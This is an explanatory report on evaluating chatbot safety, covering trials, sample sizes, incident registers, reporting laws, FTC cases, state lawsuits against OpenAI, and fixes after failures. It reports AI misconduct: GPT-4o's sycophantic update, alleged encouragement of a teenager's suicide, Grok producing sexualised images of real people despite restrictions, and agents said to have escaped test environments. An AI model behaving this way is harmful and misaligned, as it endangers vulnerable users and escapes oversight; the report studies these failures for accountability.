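Sensitivity is the medical term for recall. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant and brought no more false alarms, but finding more cancers does not necessarily help more patients. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused illness, and treating them does only harm.

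Interval cancers, which appear between screenings after a clear result, are a better measure of benefit because screening should prevent them. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes them as aggressive, with a relatively poor prognosis. Counting deaths would be better still, but it would take many more women and many more years.

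Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. This narrowly met the trial's goal of showing that AI makes them at most 20% more common, but it did not show that AI reduces them. The result is useful because AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

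The published rates imply that screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, while only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. The rest of the additional cancers may include some that would have appeared years later and some that would never have caused harm. The expert panel is optimistic because most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes.

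A company that advertised only the rise in sensitivity would be reporting the more flattering result. A trial would need about 1.2 million women, eleven times as many as this trial had, for a good chance of confirming a 12% fall in interval cancers.

### Randomised trials of chatbots

The best-known trial of chatbot use and wellbeing came from MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or free).

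Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but so did time spent with other people. Neither change is evidence of an effect of ChatGPT, because every group used it, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could have caused the changes.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not assign the amount of use at random, so heavy use may cause loneliness, or people who are becoming lonelier may turn to the chatbot more.

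The comparison between voice and text is stronger. Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same time with the chatbot. But the voices led people to talk for longer, so comparing people with equal use partly undoes the randomisation.

A later trial included a group with almost no AI use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users and blocked their access to AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also met more people in person. A difference of that size would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. Participants' emotional state and wider wellbeing did not change significantly.

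The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the block ended, but only 442 people answered the follow-up survey (76% of the two-week group and 66% of the other). Participants also knew which group they were in and may have expected to feel better without AI. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the trial provides little evidence about people who rely on it in a crisis.

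Researchers can also randomise how a chatbot behaves. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), some participants talked to an AI that sought a relationship with them and others to one that avoided it. The relationship-seeking AI made people feel better at the time, but this effect faded over repeated sessions, and the AI did not improve their psychological or social health. A company that measured only users' mood after one conversation would have overestimated the benefit of this design.

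#### Testing a safety feature

These trials tested chatbot use or design in general, not safety features such as break reminders or crisis referrals. Research on referrals often measures only what the chatbot does. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) counted how many times, up to ten, a user could refuse outside help before the chatbot stopped recommending it. That is a clear measure of persistence, but it cannot show whether a persistent chatbot persuades people to seek help or drives them away.

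Many people who are offered help on the website of the Dutch suicide-prevention helpline do not use it. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) report in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* that about 3,800 people a month take the site's anonymous test for suicidal thoughts. Although 70% score high, fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. The researchers therefore set up a randomised trial of a short online exercise meant to overcome people's reasons for not getting in touch.

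A chatbot company could run a similar trial by randomly varying the wording of its referrals and counting how many users tap the hotline number. The result would be much better evidence than the number of hotlines displayed, though calling a hotline does not ensure that a user is safe.

### How many users a trial would need

A trial of 981 people over four weeks can measure average loneliness but not rare, serious harm. If 10 in every 100,000 users were hospitalised after a suicide attempt each month, about 0.1 hospitalisations would be expected among 981 people.

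A staged release could include far more people. The company would give a new safety feature to a random half of its users for a month, compare the two halves, and then give it to everyone. If *p*₁ is the rate of harm without the feature and *p*₂ the rate with it, the number of users needed in each half is about:

7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real fall at the usual 5% significance level. The table applies the formula to invented rates.

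| Harms per 100,000 users a month without the feature | Users per half if the feature prevents 50% | If it prevents 20% | If it prevents 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47,000 | 350,000 | 1.5 million |
| 10 | 470,000 | 3.5 million | 15 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 35 million | 150 million |

If there are 10 harms per 100,000 and the feature prevents a fifth of them, the company would compare about 350 hospitalisations in one half of the trial with 280 in the other. A large chatbot service has enough users for that, but the example assumes the feature reaches everyone at risk. If only a tenth of the people who come to harm reveal their distress to the chatbot, the feature can prevent only 2% of harms, and each half would need about 390 million users.

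The company could do much better by randomising people when its detector flags them. If 1% of flagged users came to serious harm within a month and the feature lowered this to 0.8%, about 35,000 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 1.2 million ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, so recruitment would take days. The result would apply only to people the detector catches.

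Withholding a crisis feature from half the people who need it is hard to justify if the company already knows that it works. It is easier to defend when nobody knows whether it works, or when the company has too few trained reviewers to serve everyone at once and a lottery is a fair way to decide who goes first.

### Why harm from chatbots is harder to count

The calculation assumes that researchers learn who was hospitalised. A crash leaves damage and often a police report, and Waymo's sensors record it. A chatbot company sees only that a user has stopped writing. The person may have gone to bed, called a friend, switched to another chatbot or died. If researchers learned of only one hospitalisation in ten, the trial would need 350,000 people per group instead of 35,000. If the feature's referrals brought more people to hospital, the protected group could also look worse, because more of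 its attempts would enter the records.

Cause is also harder to establish. People who discuss suicide with a chatbot are already at higher risk. If their risk is ten times the average and the chatbot lowers it by a tenth, they will still die by suicide at nine times the average rate, and the chatbot will appear dangerous. A harmful chatbot used mostly by people at low risk could appear safe. Randomisation solves this problem for groups, but it cannot establish whether a particular person would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently.

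Following users over time is difficult even when they agree to it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and tried to reach them again about a year later, but only 439 replied. Suppose that 5% of those who replied had come to serious harm, compared with 15% of those who did not. The true rate would be over 11%, but the replies would show only 5%, less than half of it. The study corrected statistically for dropout, but any such correction depends on assumptions about the people who did not reply.

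Conversations with chatbots are private, and people may write differently if they know researchers will read them. In a trial of the companion app Replika, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers therefore asked for the chat logs only at the end. Companies already have the logs, but *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) attributes the small number of studies on companion app users to limited access to such data.

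Trials also tend to exclude the people for whom safety matters most. An Australian trial of an app for young adults with suicidal thoughts, *The effect of a therapeutic smartphone application on suicidal ideation*, excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past month or had ever been diagnosed with psychosis or bipolar disorder, to keep the trial safe. This was responsible, but the results may not apply to those groups. Researchers also have to step in if they learn during a trial that someone is in immediate danger, which changes the outcome they are trying to measure.

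If users consent, a health authority could match a chatbot company's list of trial participants with hospital records and give the company only the totals for each group. The company would not see anyone's medical history or share any conversations with the authority. The match would fail for people who registered with a false name or age, including many of the teenagers whom age prediction is meant to identify.

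## Incident registers, reporting laws and court cases

Most of what the public knows about harm from chatbots comes from individual cases that reach a newspaper, a regulator or a court. An incident is an event in which a service caused or contributed to harm, or in which a safety feature failed in use. A single well-documented incident can disprove a claim that a type of failure never happens, but it does not show how often that failure happens. A poorly documented incident may not show which part of the service failed.

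### What an incident record needs

Much can remain unknown about a heavily reported case, as with the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and OpenAI filed its answer that November.

| What a record should hold | The Raine case |
|---|---|
| Date | April 2025, after months of conversations |
| Service and version | ChatGPT, running GPT-4o |
| What happened | His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide; OpenAI denies that it caused his death |
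| Severity | Death |
| Safety feature involved | His parents allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nothing stopped the conversations; OpenAI says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times |
| Source | Court filings by both sides |
| People exposed | Unknown |

Both statements about the safety feature could be true. A detector can flag hundreds of messages, and the model can recommend help a hundred times, while the conversation continues and no person intervenes. Anyone relying on a register that recorded only one side's number would identify the wrong fault.

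The version matters because OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so nobody can repeat the conversation in the app to see whether a fix worked. The number of people exposed is the hardest item to get because only OpenAI could count them. One death would suggest a much greater danger if 50 users had similarly long conversations about suicide with the same version than if 500,000 did.

A record also has to show whether each statement is an allegation, an admission or a finding, and be updated when that status changes. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework in 2025 with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. Shared criteria help, but outsiders can fill in only those for which the information is public.

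### The two main public registers

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions. Anyone can send in a link, usually to a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already listed. Each entry names the alleged developer, the organisation that used the system and the people harmed. The database passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. Stanford University's yearly *AI Index* uses it to track incidents over time, and reports 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025.

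The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is mostly automatic. Software scans news from around the world, groups articles that seem to describe the same event, and sorts events into incidents, which led to harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have. This method finds far more events than volunteers would, but each event gets less checking. The two registers' totals are not comparable because the registers collect and define events differently.

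Neither register can give an incident rate. The rise from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025 is 55%, but if people used AI twice as much in 2025, recorded incidents per use fell by 22%. The share of incidents that reach the press also changes. If 1,000 people were harmed one year and journalists reported 5% of the cases, the register would gain 50 entries. If 800 were harmed the next year and journalists, now more interested in the subject, reported 10%, it would gain 80 entries even though harm had fallen by a fifth.

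Lawsuits distort the trend further, because one day of filings can produce a burst of articles about events from several years earlier. Some failures will hardly ever appear in a press-based register. A parent who receives no alert usually doesn't know there was anything to report, so the register would contain few missed alerts even if the system missed most cases. Registers are better for finding kinds of failure that testers had not thought of, and for checking whether a failure that a company calls unprecedented has happened before.

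### What the reporting laws require

Mandatory reporting can reveal incidents that no journalist heard about, as the federal crash-reporting rule does for driverless cars. Four sets of reporting rules now cover AI companies in California, New York and the European Union.

| Rule | Who reports what | To whom, and how fast | Applies from | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models: "critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 | Anonymised yearly summaries, from January 2027 |
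| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots: the number of crisis referrals, and their procedures for suicidal users | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention, once a year | Safety duties from 1 January 2026, reports from 1 July 2027 | The reported data, on the office's website |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the largest models: safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Yearly reports by that office |
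| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models: "serious incidents" | The European AI Office and national authorities, within 2 to 15 days under the code | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | No routine publication of individual reports |

None of the American reports is due to become public before January 2027, so there are no official totals yet to compare with those from the press-based registers.

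#### Catastrophes and ordinary harm

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Critical safety incidents under the law include harm from such a risk, a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, and the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. The RAISE Act, as amended, follows the same approach.

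Suppose a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT about a suicide plan, the detector misses it, no parent gets an alert, and the teenager dies. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would normally require OpenAI to report the death. A thousand such deaths would not change that, because each would be a separate event and none would involve the kinds of danger the laws list.

SB 243 is meant to address this kind of harm. It defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which may well include ChatGPT. But the yearly report has to include only the number of times the operator referred users to a crisis service. It doesn't have to count cases where the operator should have made a referral but didn't, such as the 15-year-old's. If an operator's detector stopped working for a month, the operator would report fewer referrals, and a reader could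 mistake this for less distress among its users.

The referral count, like the rise in hotline displays that OpenAI cited, has no denominator. The state could make the figure much more informative by asking for the number of users and an estimate of missed cases, based on a sample of conversations read by clinicians. SB 243 requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, which gives the state some basis for asking how they got their numbers. The law also lets people harmed by a violation sue, so a court might see more than the Office of Suicide Prevention does.

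The EU's rules focus on powerful models, but the AI Act counts a single death, or serious harm to one person's health, as a serious incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. Under the code of practice, a provider must send a first report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health. It must report even if it only reasonably suspects the connection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta has not, but the Act still requires it to report serious incidents without undue delay.

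A report must include the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the company's response and the root cause, which is close to a full incident record. The duty has two weaknesses. It applies to the model, so it is less clear whether a company has to report a death in which the model answered well but the alert to a parent failed. The time limit also starts only when the company learns of the incident, which may never happen.

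A separate duty in the Act covers systems classed as high-risk, such as hiring software. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone it. The delay matters little here because an ordinary chatbot is not in that class.

### Evidence before the claim

American consumer law regulates what companies say about their products, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Since a 1972 decision involving the drug company Pfizer, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has held that an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, a requirement called substantiation. How much evidence is reasonable depends on the product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefits of a true one, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement says that tests support a claim, the advertiser must have those tests.

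The FTC can win a substantiation case by proving that the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim, without proving that the product fails. Good results obtained later do not cure the violation.

The standard applies only to objective claims, such as "we alert parents within an hour" or "our safeguards reduce exposure to harmful content". A slogan such as "we care about families" is usually puffery, the legal term for a boast too vague for anyone to rely on. Companies therefore have some reason to prefer vague claims, although the FTC also considers what an advertisement implies. For example, parents who read that a service sends alerts about self-harm could reasonably infer that it catches most serious cases, even if a help page says it may not.

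#### Three FTC cases about AI

Three recent settlements show what the FTC expects of evidence for AI products. No court tested the allegations, because all three companies settled.

In November 2024 the FTC acted against Evolv, which sells weapon scanners to schools and had advertised that they used AI to detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects. According to the FTC, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. The school made the scanner more sensitive, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. Evolv's claim covered both missed weapons and false alarms, so it needed evidence about both. The settlement bars the company from misrepresenting how well its scanners detect weapons, how often they raise false alarms, or what tests of them have found. It also required Evolv to let some schools cancel their contracts.

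IntelliVision advertised its facial recognition software as among the most accurate on the market, free of racial and gender bias, and trained on millions of faces. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 people, with altered copies of those images added, and that the software was not among the 100 best that a federal laboratory had tested. The FTC's order requires competent and reliable testing before the company makes further claims about accuracy or bias. Qualified people must carry out the tests objectively, using methods that experts in the field accept. The company must keep a record of the dates, methods and results, the number and source of the images, and anything that contradicts the results.

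The FTC's case against Workado, announced in April 2025, most closely resembles the problems with chatbot safety scores. Workado advertised that its tool for recognising AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, little better than chance, because the developer had trained the model mainly on academic writing. The 98% figure may have been correct, but for the wrong kind of text. Workado must now have competent and reliable evidence for any claim it makes about effectiveness, and must keep that evidence.

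By the same reasoning, a test set of invented conversations in which users state their plans outright would be weak support for a claim about real teenagers, who often hint. A high score from the model alone would be even weaker support for a claim about alerts. But the FTC has not specified what recall a crisis detector needs, and its three orders bind only the companies that agreed to them. Other companies can learn from the orders what the FTC considers adequate, but they do not have to publish their evidence, so the public may never see it unless somebody sues.

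### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June, and Oregon followed on 17 November. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a republished Platformer article, explains that the October cases rest mainly on consumer protection laws, so they may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product.

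*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states behind the eight lawsuits share lawyers and that large passages of the suits are identical. The suits are therefore not independent investigations. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that the attorneys general filed separately so that each could use their own state's law. As a result, different judges and juries could reach different conclusions about the same sentence in OpenAI's marketing.

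#### The statements in dispute

The complaints challenge claims about safety and about how capable and reliable ChatGPT is. *Defective Products* (Kampmark, 2026), an opinion column hostile to OpenAI, quotes Arizona's complaint at length. The last column of the table lists evidence that could help decide each dispute.

| What OpenAI allegedly told the public | What the states allege | Evidence that could help decide it |
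|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is suitable for teenagers and "safe by default" | It has coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others | Rates of harmful replies on teenagers' accounts, and what managers knew of them |
| There are "limits" on "risky or unsafe requests" | Some safeguards are easy to get around | Results of the company's own attempts to get around them |
| ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing | OpenAI rushed releases and undermined safety for profit | Test plans, release dates and objections from staff |
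| It gives reliable medical advice | Some of its advice is dangerous | Error rates on real medical questions |
| The teen version has stronger safeguards | Oregon says they are easy to bypass and that parents got no alerts | Records of which conversations the software flagged and which alerts went out |

These claims differ in how easily a court could test them. Nebraska objects in its suit to the claim that ChatGPT "puts safety first", according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI could argue that this is puffery. The states could reply with examples of managers choosing an earlier release over a safety test, if the internal documents contain any. An age rating is more concrete, since it indicates that a child of 13 can use the app. But no fixed rate of harmful replies separates a suitable app from an unsuitable one, and a jury would have to decide what a reasonable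 parent understood the rating to mean.

The Florida Office of the Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by citing OpenAI's page on parental controls and responds, "Not so."

#### The evidence cited so far

The complaints draw on research, warnings from former employees and other insiders, and earlier lawsuits. Opsahl reports that Iowa's petition cites suits by parents who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their child's suicide, or told their son that a fatal combination of drugs was safe. These allegations may prove well founded, but repeating them in a second lawsuit does not make them findings. In the passage Kampmark quotes, Arizona's complaint is careful to refer to "allegations that mass shooters have been aided and abetted". A reader who treated each complaint as a separate source could count the same death several times.

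Warnings from insiders may be stronger evidence, because consumer cases often depend on what the company knew. Their value depends on details such as which test an employee asked for, who refused it, and whether the product went on sale anyway. An insider who left before a feature existed can say little about whether it works.

Timing is another weakness. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that all the allegations in the October suits may concern events before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August. The states answer that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous. That uncertainty is a fair reason to investigate the current version, but it is not evidence that the version is dangerous. The timing matters less to the claim of past deception, because OpenAI's later changes don't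 affect whether a statement made to parents in 2024 was true at the time.

Oregon's 53-page complaint challenges the teen version. According to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), state officials wrote that it did not alert parents when a young user asked about subjects including suicide and eating disorders. If Oregon means that alerts never arrive, the claim is too broad, because Common Sense Media's testers received two after the launch. If it means that alerts failed to arrive in particular tests, it will matter when the accounts were linked, as it did in OpenAI's dispute with those testers. Oregon also alleges that OpenAI often fails to confirm that a parent has agreed to a child using ChatGPT. OpenAI's records could settle this fairly easily by showing what share of teenagers' accounts have any confirmation from a parent.

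Attorney General Dan Rayfield told OPB that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit. The case does not depend on one, because it alleges that OpenAI misled Oregon's consumers, so the $2.035 billion the state seeks is not an estimate of the harm ChatGPT has done there. The state's announcement, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026), asserts that OpenAI "knows that ChatGPT is harming children". Oregon will need documents or testimony to prove that.

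OpenAI had reason to expect the legal theory, because the Oregon Department of Justice (2024) had already warned businesses in its guidance that the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act applies to AI.

#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI did not immediately comment on Oregon's suit. It responded to the October suits by saying that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It added that "no system can be perfect" and that it would keep working with experts on more safeguards.

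The admission that no system is perfect is reasonable, but it is equally true of a service that misses 1% of crises and one that misses 60%. "Industry-leading" is a comparison, like IntelliVision's claim to have some of the most accurate software on the market. To support it, OpenAI would need to compare how well its protections work with how well its competitors' do, rather than list more features.

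OpenAI was more specific in its reply to Florida, quoted in Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). It said that it gives users the more protective version when it is not confident of their age. Outsiders can partly test this claim. Common Sense Media's testers wrote as 13-year-olds for a week on accounts registered to adults, and the accounts stayed in the adult version. OpenAI might respond that it was still confident, though wrongly, that these users were adults. Its statement would then be literally true but would do little to reassure parents, and a court would have to ask how parents were likely to understand it.

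The republished Platformer article predicts that OpenAI will argue that the US Constitution protects ChatGPT's replies as speech, that the people harmed were already in crisis, and that the company has strengthened its protections over the past year. The second argument could matter a great deal in a suit over one person's death, because it is very hard to establish what would have happened without the chatbot. It is a less complete answer to a charge of deception, because a state can argue that OpenAI misled parents about a safety feature even if nobody can prove that the feature would have saved a particular child.

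The article describes a case against Meta as the model for these suits. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, the company knew they were not. In August 2026 a judge ordered another $567 million in relief. The verdict shows that such a case can succeed, but it is not evidence about ChatGPT.

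### What a court can compel

Outside testers and invited evaluators see only what a company's app or management lets them see. In a lawsuit, the other side can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can punish a company that refuses or destroys records. For a claim about parental alerts, useful documents would include early tests of the detector, estimates of missed cases, records of the reviewers' queue length, and messages about whether to tell parents about the gaps.

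Courts can also order companies to hand over data from real conversations. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. If one in 2,000 of them contained signs of suicidal intent, the sample would include about 10,000 such conversations, enough to estimate how often the model failed to recommend help. With the matching records of flags and alerts, it would also be possible to estimate how often the detector failed. The public evidence about ChatGPT lacks a sample of this kind, though the publishers' lawyers wanted this one for a different purpose.

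An attorney general can often demand information before suing. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that a group of states had asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics, and that the company said it was cooperating. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. Their answers could contain the denominators that the incident registers lack.

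A successful case could also produce new evidence through its remedies. Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, reports that Arkansas wants OpenAI to stop testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. The states are mainly concerned about AI agents that escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, notes that they also want court orders changing how ChatGPT works. An order to count missed crises every quarter would be more useful than a halt to testing for parents deciding whether to rely on an alert.

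#### Delay and secrecy

Court cases are slow. The states that sued Meta in 2023 reached a settlement in August 2026. If the October suits took as long, they would end in about 2029. OpenAI would probably have replaced every model mentioned in the complaints by then. A verdict could still establish whether the company misled people in 2026, but parents would need other evidence about the product their children were using at the time of the verdict.

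Much of what the lawyers see may also stay secret. Judges often let companies mark documents as confidential, and conversations about suicide deserve protection anyway. If the parties settle, the public may learn the amount and the promised changes but not whether any of the disputed statements were false. States could reduce this problem by insisting that companies publish their main error rates as part of any settlement, which can be done without revealing anyone's conversations.

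#### The incentive not to measure

The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage a company from finding out how its product performs. Suppose one company samples its conversations and estimates that its alerts miss 40% of serious cases, while a competitor with an equally bad system never checks. If both advertise their alerts, a state can use the first company's estimate to prove that the company knew about the problem. The state would have a harder time proving that the competitor knew, even though the competitor took less care.

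The substantiation rule partly corrects this, because the competitor had no reasonable basis for claiming that its alerts worked. But the rule covers only objective claims. The competitor could avoid it by promising less, for example that parents "may" receive alerts in some situations, and still not measure whether the alerts work.

Aviation offers a partial solution. American pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential NASA system within ten days usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator for breaking a rule. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for chatbots could protect a company that promptly reported a newly discovered fault and warned its users, but leave it fully liable for harm that had already occurred or for continuing to advertise the broken feature. Like news stories, such reports would not show how often chatbots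 fail, but they could reveal faults that only the company could notice.

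## What companies changed after failures, and whether it worked

After a chatbot fails, the people who still use it need to know whether the company has fixed the fault. To show that it has, the company first describes what went wrong, finds the cause and changes the service. It then needs to compare the old and new versions on a test that the old one fails, and to show that the failure has become rarer in real use.

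When one of these steps is missing, the others are weaker evidence that the fix worked. A company that has not found the cause of a failure may have removed only one symptom. If the faulty version would also have passed the test, the new version's pass is not evidence that the repair worked. Outsiders can sometimes supply results from before and after a change, as Common Sense Media did when it repeated its prompts after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, but they can rarely establish the cause.

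### Corrective-action records for medical devices

Medical device makers must document most of these steps. US rules, which have followed the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026, require them to investigate the cause of a fault, record the correction, check that it doesn't make the device less safe, and review whether it worked. Food and Drug Administration inspectors can read these records.

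Suppose the alarm on a hospital pump sometimes fails to sound. The manufacturer traces the fault to a loose battery contact and redesigns the contact. Engineers then shake 300 old pumps and 300 new ones. The alarm fails on 12 of the old pumps and none of the new ones, which is good evidence that the redesign removed this cause. The manufacturer still has to track complaints over the following year, because something else could silence the alarm.

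For products such as pumps, as for vehicles, the public usually sees only a recall notice or an inspector's criticism, not the whole file. But an inspector can find out whether anyone tested the repair, and ordinary chatbots have no equivalent inspection. Outside engineers can also buy an old pump and test it, but they can't test a withdrawn AI model unless the company keeps it running.

The table applies the steps to three well-known failures. "Documented" means public evidence exists beyond the company's own account, "asserted" means outsiders have to take the company's word, and "missing" means nobody appears to have published the evidence.

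| | Flattering GPT-4o update | Grok's sexualised images | Tumbler Ridge shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Documented | Documented | Partly documented; OpenAI has not released the chats |
| Cause | Asserted | Missing | Asserted, and disputed in court |
| Change | Withdrawal documented, new procedures asserted | Documented for the public account | Asserted |
| Test that would have caught it | Asserted | Documented by journalists | Missing |
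| Results before and after | Missing for the withdrawn version | Missing for the private chatbot | Missing |
| Later check in real use | Asserted | Partly documented | Missing |

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, the company had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

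OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it calls an "early assessment", OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company could have documented the cause by training a version without the ratings and publishing how much less it flattered people.

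#### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they did not specifically report flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this "the wrong call". It had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process.

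To catch the fault, OpenAI needed to measure something that flattery doesn't improve, such as how often the model endorses a plan that independent readers consider reckless. A larger user trial would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. If 60% of people prefer a flattering reply to an honest one, a trial that counts preferences will favour the flattering model whether it includes a thousand people or a million.

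#### The promised changes

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, and to let volunteers try a model before launch "in some cases". With that qualifier, a single launch without a volunteer trial would not break the promise.

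The new sycophancy tests appeared fairly quickly, in OpenAI's August 2025 documentation for GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early measurements from real use, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Kirgis and colleagues also found less sycophancy from GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app, which supports the direction of OpenAI's result. But OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the version of GPT-4o in use that summer and gave no score for the version it had withdrawn, so readers cannot tell whether the new test would have caught the April fault.

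There is less evidence that bad results now stop a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant in November 2025 despite its worse score on emotional reliance. That may have been reasonable, since failures on the test were still fairly rare. To show that the promise affects its launch decisions, OpenAI would have to publish the score at which it would have held the model back, or describe a launch it stopped.

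Withdrawing the update also restored the earlier version without showing that it was safe. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update came out, so his parents' allegations concern earlier versions of GPT-4o. A company that judges a fix by whether the service behaves as it did before can miss faults the earlier version already had.

### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in their photos. Grok's account on X posts its replies publicly, so outsiders could count them. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh monitored the account for 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 of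 Grok's images, and DW reports that 2% of the people in revealing clothing appeared to be minors.

xAI's first response was to limit image generation to paying subscribers. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reports that critics called this insulting and ineffective. It made anonymous abuse harder, but a subscriber could still request the same picture. In mid-January X announced that Grok's public account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

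#### The journalists' retest

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters then tested the restrictions. They gave the Grok chatbot fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's reprint, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, gives the counts. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. In 31 of the 45 first-round cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the images would be used to degrade the person. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any.

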